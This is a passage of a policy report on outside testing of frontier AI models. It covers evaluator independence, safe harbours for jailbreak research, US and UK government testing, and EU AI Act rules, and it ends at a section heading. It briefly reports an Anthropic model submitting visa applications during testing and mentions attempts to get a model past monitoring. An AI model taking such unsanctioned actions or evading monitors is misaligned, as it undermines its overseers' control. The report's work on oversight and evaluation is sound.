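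Confidentiality terms vary between contracts. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. In another, the agreement's own terms are confidential, so a tester who signed it could not have disclosed them if OpenAI hadn't published them.

FAR.AI takes money from developers but has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish non-confidential findings. It may hold back a result to prevent clear harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competition. Its non-disclosure agreements often stop it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models, but it refuses any agreement that would limit what it can say about public models.

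Secrecy also affects how evaluators work internally. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with and what its unreleased model can do, and they use a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer colleagues can challenge a conclusion before it goes to the company.

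### Who can end the access

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI could have ended METR's access at any time. Companies do use this power. For example, Anthropic decided on its own to pause outside cyber evaluations after the incidents of summer 2026, though it had good reason to.

A company doesn't always stop inviting an evaluator that criticizes its models. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic still gave Apollo access to Opus 4.6 the following year. Apollo was not among the outside testers that the Future of Life Institute found for Opus 4.7, but this may have had nothing to do with its earlier work. Outsiders can rarely tell, because a company doesn't have to explain why it didn't invite an evaluator.

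METR was thus financially independent of OpenAI in the GPT-5.6 Sol test, apart from the free access, and had considerable control over the scope. OpenAI controlled selection, publication and continued access. Evaluators' funding statements cover payment, which is easier to fix without the company's consent than scope, selection, publication or access.

### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. It requires evaluators to be free of organisational or financial control by the developer and to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

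Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist has many gaps. It covers whether staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are about to join one. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment that METR published in November 2026, yet METR could truthfully answer "no" to the checklist's question. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention this either.

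Investment by a developer's rivals can also weaken an assessor's independence. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. As Bak-Coleman notes, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

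His criticism of the checklist is mostly right, and the gap in the employment question would be easy to close. A long ban on former employees would be a mistake, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at these companies. But *PNAS* asks only for disclosure, and disclosing a recent job is a small burden for an evaluator. Discussing a job with the company under assessment is more serious, and a rule requiring people in that position to step aside would exclude few evaluators.

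The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) goes further. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies, and to work alongside other organisations with different viewpoints. Evaluators cannot yet make companies accept such conditions. Two months after the letter, Transluce, which chairs the Forum, accepted an assignment at OpenAI in which it can't publish results about internal-only models.

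### A clearinghouse to choose and fund testers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI companies no longer choose or directly pay their auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors against minimum standards. Companies that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use them to support the auditors. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to companies, so auditors would have no particular client to please. The proposal draws on existing oversight of safety testing and auditing, such as the accreditation of firms that audit public companies.

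The weakness is that joining is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out, and those that join may be the ones that least need checking. The clearinghouse would also be under government oversight at a time when, as its proponents argue, Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. They want private auditors to do the technical work partly for this reason, but a politicised clearinghouse could still accredit auditors for their political loyalty. Auditors would then depend somewhat less on the companies but more on the administration in office. Even a well-run clearinghouse would leave open how much of a model auditors can see and what they may publish, unless the law settled those points too.

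A simpler alternative is an industry fund under outside management. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran, as a precedent. The proposed fund would set criteria for assessors, such as a record in red-teaming and strong security, and approve a range of methods. Companies could set it up without waiting for Congress, but they could also stop contributing. According to the plan itself, money is also not enough without professional rules and structural checks.

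### AVERI's levels of assurance

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. In a paper on frontier AI auditing published the same month, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

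Publishing the levels would make the word "audit" much more informative. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation and its long investigation of Anthropic are both "independent assessments", although METR had far better evidence for the second. The levels would let readers see this difference without studying the footnotes.

The objection is that a label can create more confidence than the audit justifies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people, or neglect the harms that affect people most. A company could pass a low-level audit and cite it in court or in its advertising. Levels also measure how thoroughly an auditor checks, and even a thorough check is of little use if the standard is weak. The top level is a long way off because auditors can't yet reliably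 detect deception by a company, and can't always detect deception by its models.

Illinois has independence rules for auditors, and bills in Congress would set separate ones for licensed verifiers. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

### Testing without an invitation

These schemes do little for a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account. The company does not select or pay this researcher, or control what they publish, but it can still end their access and may be able to sue.

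Most companies' terms of service prohibit attempts to get around a model's safeguards, though testing those safeguards requires such attempts. A researcher checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent also looks much like someone who wants to make one, so an automated system may close the researcher's account. Companies can also ban researchers after they publish their findings. Around the start of 2024, the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its model could produce near-copies of film stills. A ban can end a project midway and prevent the researcher from reproducing the results.

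In the United States, researchers risk legal action under two laws as well as the loss of their accounts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, and in 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it may not protect researchers who test for bias or dangerous medical advice, because it is about security research. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It reasoned that researchers' problems came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts rather than from section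 1201.

That reasoning is somewhat reassuring about copyright, but it confirms that the companies' own rules are the main obstacle. A careful researcher is unlikely to lose a lawsuit, but a university's lawyers may still advise against the project, and a graduate student can't afford to settle the question in court.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2024, proposed that companies make two commitments to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, since companies can't easily tell researchers from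 criminals and have a reason to favour friendly researchers. Companies could instead offer a transparent appeal after a ban.

Criminals might pose as researchers. Vetting reduces this risk for the technical safe harbour, but it also tends to exclude hobbyists, who find many jailbreaks. The risk is smaller for the legal safe harbour, because anyone who uses a jailbreak to cause harm has broken the disclosure rules and gets no protection. Companies would also give up little by offering the legal safe harbour, as few would want the publicity of suing a safety researcher.

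Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, where experts called for legal protection, standard practices and clearer terminology. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) builds on these ideas and proposes a system modelled on software security. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes that covered many kinds of flaw and included a safe harbour. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

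The coordinating centre is the most useful addition because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed. But the comparison with software is imperfect, because a programmer can usually fix a bug and check that it has gone, whereas retraining a model may only make a bad answer rarer. This makes it harder to decide when a researcher should be free to publish. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw, especially for political bias or bad advice.

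### What companies offer now

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope somewhat unclear. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it permits and encourages responsible red-teaming by "good-faith security researchers via our bug bounty program". That wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers people who aren't security researchers or who work outside the programme. The EU's code of practice also contains safe-harbour terms.

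Bug bounties pay researchers to find flaws but often require them to keep their findings confidential. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Anthropic has run similar contests for invited researchers. These programmes help companies fix their safeguards, and secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works. But they do little for a researcher who wants to tell the public how safe a model is, because the company again controls who takes part, what they test and what they can publish.

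OpenAI and Anthropic have also run researcher access programmes, which mainly provide free API credits. The credits let poorly funded academics run more tests on the public product. Credits alone don't provide a helpful-only model, early access or protection from a ban.

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to the company's next frontier models before release. OpenAI suggested that they build new evaluations or give controlled demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and said the programme would not replace its formal safety testing. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

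At least one outside group gained access and published its results. Researchers from Mondragon University and the University of Seville tested a beta version of o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), by Aitor Arrieta and colleagues, reports that they sent the model 10,080 unsafe prompts with an automated tool and confirmed 87 cases of unsafe behaviour after checking the suspicious answers by hand. The test was broad but shallow, and it came too late to change much about the model. Still, it gave two Spanish universities access to a model that outsiders would normally have needed an invitation to test.

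OpenAI doesn't seem to have made its early-access programme a regular route for outside testing. Its long November 2025 account of outside testing does not mention the programme, and the programme's page still says that applications are closed.

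## Testing by governments in the United States and Britain

A government has more leverage than a private evaluator, which can do little but complain in public if a company refuses it access. Governments buy AI, regulate the companies that sell it and can restrict their exports, so companies have some reason to agree even when officials only ask politely.

### What a government brings to a test

Some dangers are hard to test for without classified information. For example, a tester needs to know the correct answer to judge a model's advice on nuclear weapons, and most private evaluators aren't allowed to have that information. CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Specialists from other parts of the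 government may also take part.

The drawback of government testing is secrecy. Private evaluators usually hope to publish something, whereas a government tests models mainly to inform itself and can classify what it finds. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The announcement gives only this total, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any of the tests changed a release. Keeping the details secret makes sense, since a report on which steps of a weapon design a model gets right would help people trying to build the weapon. There is much less reason to withhold basic facts, such as which models CAISI tested and for how long.

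Governments can also hurt a company that defies them. After Anthropic resisted Pentagon demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, Pete Hegseth, the war secretary, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, while OpenAI, Google and several others signed agreements with the Pentagon. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. The dispute wasn't about testing, but other developers could see that they might be punished for refusing the administration something.

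CAISI's staff don't need Anthropic's goodwill the way METR or Apollo Research does. But they work for an administration that has been in court with the company, so they are less independent of politics than a private evaluator.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements were to give the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

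The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. The more than 40 evaluations seem to include tests of released models as well as unreleased ones. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI therefore often gets access to such models, which most private evaluators lack, but NIST's statement doesn't show that the agreements require developers to provide them.

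The agreement with xAI may matter most, because xAI disclosed nothing about outside testing of Grok 4.1. It gives CAISI a way to access the company's models, though the public may not learn what CAISI finds.

When CAISI finds a flaw, it tells the company, and the company decides what to do. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". The announcement mentions no power to delay a release and no access for private evaluators. Bills in Congress would give CAISI a much stronger role.

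### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a few months after Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity, but Section 3 deals with access to models.

The section applies to any "covered frontier model", which the order defines by hacking ability rather than by the computation used in training. The order tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. Because the benchmark is classified, the public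 can't work out which models are covered. A developer may also need to ask whether its model is covered, and the order provides for this.

The order then directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get a model before the public does, particularly to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. News reports often shortened the timing to 30 days before public release, which is a later date. If a company planned to release a model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government's access could start as early as 30 January, two months before the public launch.

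The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still be within the framework as the order describes it. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Section 3 imposes duties only on government agencies. Developers "would be able to" take part, and the order imposes no consequences if they don't. The section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but that limit applies only to section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and one of those powers became relevant within two weeks.

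An executive order can impose duties on private companies if a statute allows it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report the results of their own safety tests, but it did not require them to hand over a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Executive Order 14409 gives private evaluators nothing definite. The government and a developer could perhaps choose one as a trusted partner, but the stated purpose of partners is to promote secure innovation and strengthen infrastructure, with no mention of independent testing. The order also doesn't name CAISI, which NIST had described a month before the order as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The agencies in charge are the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which must consult NIST's parent department.

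The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Advocates had urged Trump to release it a day earlier, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes confusion over the selection of trusted partners. The benchmark needs to be secret because a published test of hacking ability would be easy to train for, but there is no such need for secrecy about how long the government keeps a model and who else gets it.

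### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

In mid-June, before the framework existed, the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had introduced only days earlier. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes the ban as an export control order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell Americans from foreigners.

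On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press, 2026).

Anthropic had a legal duty to obey the order, since companies that break export controls can face heavy penalties. The order required Anthropic to keep the models from certain users but, as reported, didn't require it to let anyone test them. It still gave officials a strong position in the talks that followed, because Anthropic needed their consent to sell its best products again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

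The administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, although it said the model was below its own risk threshold and that such an approval process shouldn't become "the long-term default". About 20 customers had approval at first, and Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials were deciding customer by customer.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but refusing would have been very risky. Its main rival had just lost two flagship models for two weeks, and OpenAI was exploring a public share offering, which a dispute with the government could have disrupted.

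Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing who got the model with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, criticized the action against Fable on its merits. He had reviewed an Amazon analysis of research on the model and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Officials may have had classified evidence that Stamos hadn't seen. Trahan's complaint is harder to answer because it applies even if the officials were right about both models.

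### Does the government now approve releases?

In July 2026 CNBC reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use the latest models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, since officials can approve each customer without approving the release, but the difference is small for a company that wants to sell to the public.

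Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's "current approach". They say this in passing and give no example. Their description fits June 2026 well, but it is weak evidence for December. The newer agreement that the government and the companies signed in September doesn't include an approval step, and the framework that might settle the question was still secret that month. It is therefore unclear whether developers now wait for official consent before each major release.

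### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadline

The September agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump published on Truth Social. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check it too, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system.

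The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. The SI Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

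The SI Force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, an incident described in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. But participants in the first official meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

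The deadline for auditors came out of a meeting with the companies on 3 December. The White House published it that evening in a post on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, take on an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for its technical controls |
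| January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check whether it has kept its promises |

The auditor deadline covers only the six companies that signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. Hashim and colleagues describe the deadline more broadly, as applying to frontier developers.

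The pledges are voluntary, and the SI Force's legal authority is unclear. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline, since the White House attached no penalty to the dates. The task force may not need a penalty, because the Pentagon is a large customer for AI and the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers. The FTC might even be able to argue that a company deceived consumers if it publicly promised to hire an auditor and then didn't, though the argument would be weak.

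The accord asks auditors to assess whether a company's controls work, but it is also unclear what they may see. An evaluator could test the controls by trying to get a model past the monitoring, as METR's employee did at Anthropic, but a consulting firm could apparently satisfy the accord just as well by reading policies and interviewing staff. The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor are still not fully defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

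The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors would presumably use, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The audit requirement may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both already have outside evaluators inside the company. It could change more at SpaceX, because xAI has not said who tests its models.

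### Britain's institute

UK AISI also depends on the companies' consent, because it has no statutory power to demand a model. It is part of the government's technology department. When the government founded it in 2023, ministers said it would not be a regulator.

The institute's access therefore varies. It saw OpenAI's prototype safeguards before the release of GPT-5.5, but it received Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release. A law could set minimum requirements, such as which version the institute receives and how long before launch.

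Britain has less power over these companies than the United States does, because most of them are American and even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has a parent company in California. UK AISI mainly offers skill. A company that gives it access gets free testing by people who can find a universal jailbreak in six hours. This has made voluntary access work better than one might expect, at least while the institute's findings help the company and don't delay a product. When OpenAI fixed that jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the institute couldn't make the company delay the model until the fix had been checked.

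The Labour Party promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025, and its present plans are unclear.

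### When a voluntary agreement stops being voluntary

Officials and companies use the word "voluntary" for very different situations. The consequences of refusing distinguish them more clearly. Under a voluntary agreement, the company can refuse and lose little except goodwill. A request is risky to refuse when the company can legally say no but the government could respond in other ways, such as by imposing export controls or withdrawing contracts. A legal duty exists when a law, or an order made under one, requires the company to act and sets a penalty if it doesn't.

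| Case | What the government wanted | Would refusal break the law? | What refusal could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's tests | Access to models | No | Goodwill and some bad publicity |
| CAISI's agreements | Access to models, often with fewer safeguards | No known duty | Little in 2024, possibly more now |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access before partners get a model | No | Nothing under the order itself |
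| GPT-5.6 Sol | Release only to approved customers | Apparently not | Perhaps an order like the one against Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No use by foreign nationals | Yes | Legal penalties |
| The SI Force's deadline | An external auditor by 31 December | Apparently not | Unclear |

The wording of a government request is a poor guide to whether a company can safely refuse it. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report in November 2026, and Anthropic refused. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict its newest product in June, and OpenAI complied within days. The White House's request was far more burdensome, but of the two bodies, only the White House could plausibly have done serious damage to the company it asked.

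A voluntary testing agreement can also become less voluntary while its text stays the same. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, either could probably have left with little consequence beyond some embarrassment. Even without a threat from the government, a company that left its CAISI agreement today would have to consider whether the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and runs export controls, would treat its next model more harshly.

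The one advantage of a costly request over a law is speed. Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Mythos appeared, and officials who believed the next model could help attackers get into hospitals and banks had a reason not to wait for one. But a law would specify which models it covers, what officials may ask for and when they must answer. It would also give companies something to challenge. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon over the "supply chain risk" label because the label was a formal decision, whereas OpenAI would have had a hard time suing over a restriction it had agreed to.

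## What European Union law requires

Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a company to open a frontier model to inspection and fine the company for refusing. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has this power. It comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use it. The Act gives private evaluators no right to test models. Most of the large Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to involving private evaluators, but the code allows exceptions.

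### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, and its guidance on AI agents indicates that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

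The threshold covers more models each year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts about 18 models above the threshold in May 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the frontier. The few existing evaluators could not test nearly that many models.

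Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required companies to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article doesn't specify who must do the testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives. A company could therefore comply with Article 55 even if its own staff ran every test, and CSIS reads the Act the same way.

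### When the code requires an outsider

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show they comply with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the companies' own tests.

The rule applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. An evaluator who tests only a model's hacking ability doesn't satisfy the rule for the other three.

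The outside tests are part of a full risk assessment, which the company must complete before placing the model on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment before releasing an update that materially changes what the model can do, although it can reuse earlier work that is still valid. During development, the code calls only for lighter tests, which don't have to involve outsiders.

A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any outsider tests it. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules can cover a model used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that writes most of a company's product code might fit that description, but this interpretation is untested.

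To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and be free of its control when reaching conclusions. The code sets no limit on fees comparable to FAR.AI's 10% cap, so it is unclear how much a company can pay an evaluator before the evaluator becomes dependent on it. The definition also does not exclude government institutes, so a company could apparently meet the requirement with UK AISI as its only independent evaluator.

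### The two exceptions

A company doesn't need an outside evaluator for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. This requires that:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, could materially increase the risk.

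The older model must qualify as a safe reference. It must either have been through the full risk assessment, with its report already at the AI Office, or have been on the market when the Commission published the code. In both cases, the company must also know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

This exception makes sense for a cheaper or slightly updated version of a well-tested model. The weak point is the reference model, because a model from before July 2025 can qualify even if no outsider ever tested it. A company could also compare each new model with the one before it and find a negligible increase every time, until the latest model was much more capable than the last one an outsider had examined. The code calls for a wide safety margin where the comparison is uncertain, but it doesn't limit how many times in a row a company can do this.

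The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic, since even METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 for lack of capacity, but it gives companies little reason to help increase the number of qualified evaluators.

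A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its Model Report, a document on the model's risks that it sends to the AI Office. The AI Office can check the justification, but the public may never see it because companies publish only summaries and can remove sensitive details.

The requirement was stronger in the first draft of the code, which called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Companies objected that compulsory outside testing went beyond the Act, as CSIS recounts, while Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped chair the drafting, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The companies have a point, since Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers, but the code is voluntary,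 so it can ask for more than the Act does.

### How much access evaluators should get

The code asks companies to provide outside evaluators with the same kinds of resources as their own testing teams:

| Resource | What the code asks for |
|---|---|
| Model | "Adequate" access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, word probabilities, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards |
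| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most |
| Other support | Enough computing power, staff and engineering help |

Companies also can't store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model, or its answers, without the evaluators' express permission. In return, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

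The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" give the company a lot of discretion. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. One company could read this as requiring access to activations, while another could conclude that access to the chain of thought was enough. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three Access Levels partly to settle what access is appropriate, but the Commission does not appear to have issued its own guidance on this.

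The code gives 20 business days only as an example, so a shorter test doesn't automatically breach a signatory's commitment. Still, some recent tests of signatories' models look too short, such as Apollo Research's three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other evaluators may have had longer, and the code doesn't require every outside evaluator to get 20 days. But three days would be difficult to defend if OpenAI relied on Apollo alone to assess the risk of losing control of the model.

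### A worked example

Suppose a signatory wants to release a more capable successor to a model it sells in Europe. The older model has been through the full assessment, so it can serve as the safe reference. The company compares the two models for each of the four risks.

| Risk | Older model's score | New model's score | Other relevant changes | Does the "similarly safe" exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
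| Cyberattacks | 41% | 63% | None | No |
| Loss of control | 50% | 50% | Can work alone for days instead of hours | No |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 58% | 58% | None | Yes |
| Manipulation | 35% | 34% | None | Yes |

The company can't use the exception for cyberattacks because the new model is much better at hacking. The loss-of-control scores haven't changed, but the new model can work unsupervised for days, so it could cause harm in ways the older one couldn't. The company therefore needs outside evaluators for both risks.

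For example, a company publishes a call for evaluators and leaves it open for 20 business days. A qualified organisation agrees to test the model's hacking ability and gets access to a helpful-only version for another 20 business days. The company must therefore begin its search at least eight weeks before launch. Every organisation qualified to test for loss of control is fully booked. The company can go ahead without that test, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty and explain its failed search to the AI Office. It could not have used this exception if it had begun looking only a week before launch.

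If the outside evaluator finds that the new model can break into hospital networks, the evaluator can't stop the release. The code forbids the company to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but the company judges this itself, using criteria it wrote. It must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's findings affected its decision. The full report is due by launch day, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The AI Office may therefore learn the details only once the model is on sale.

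The company has to give an outside tester access to its model for one of the four risks. It could probably release a smaller, weaker model without giving any outsider access.

### Access after the release

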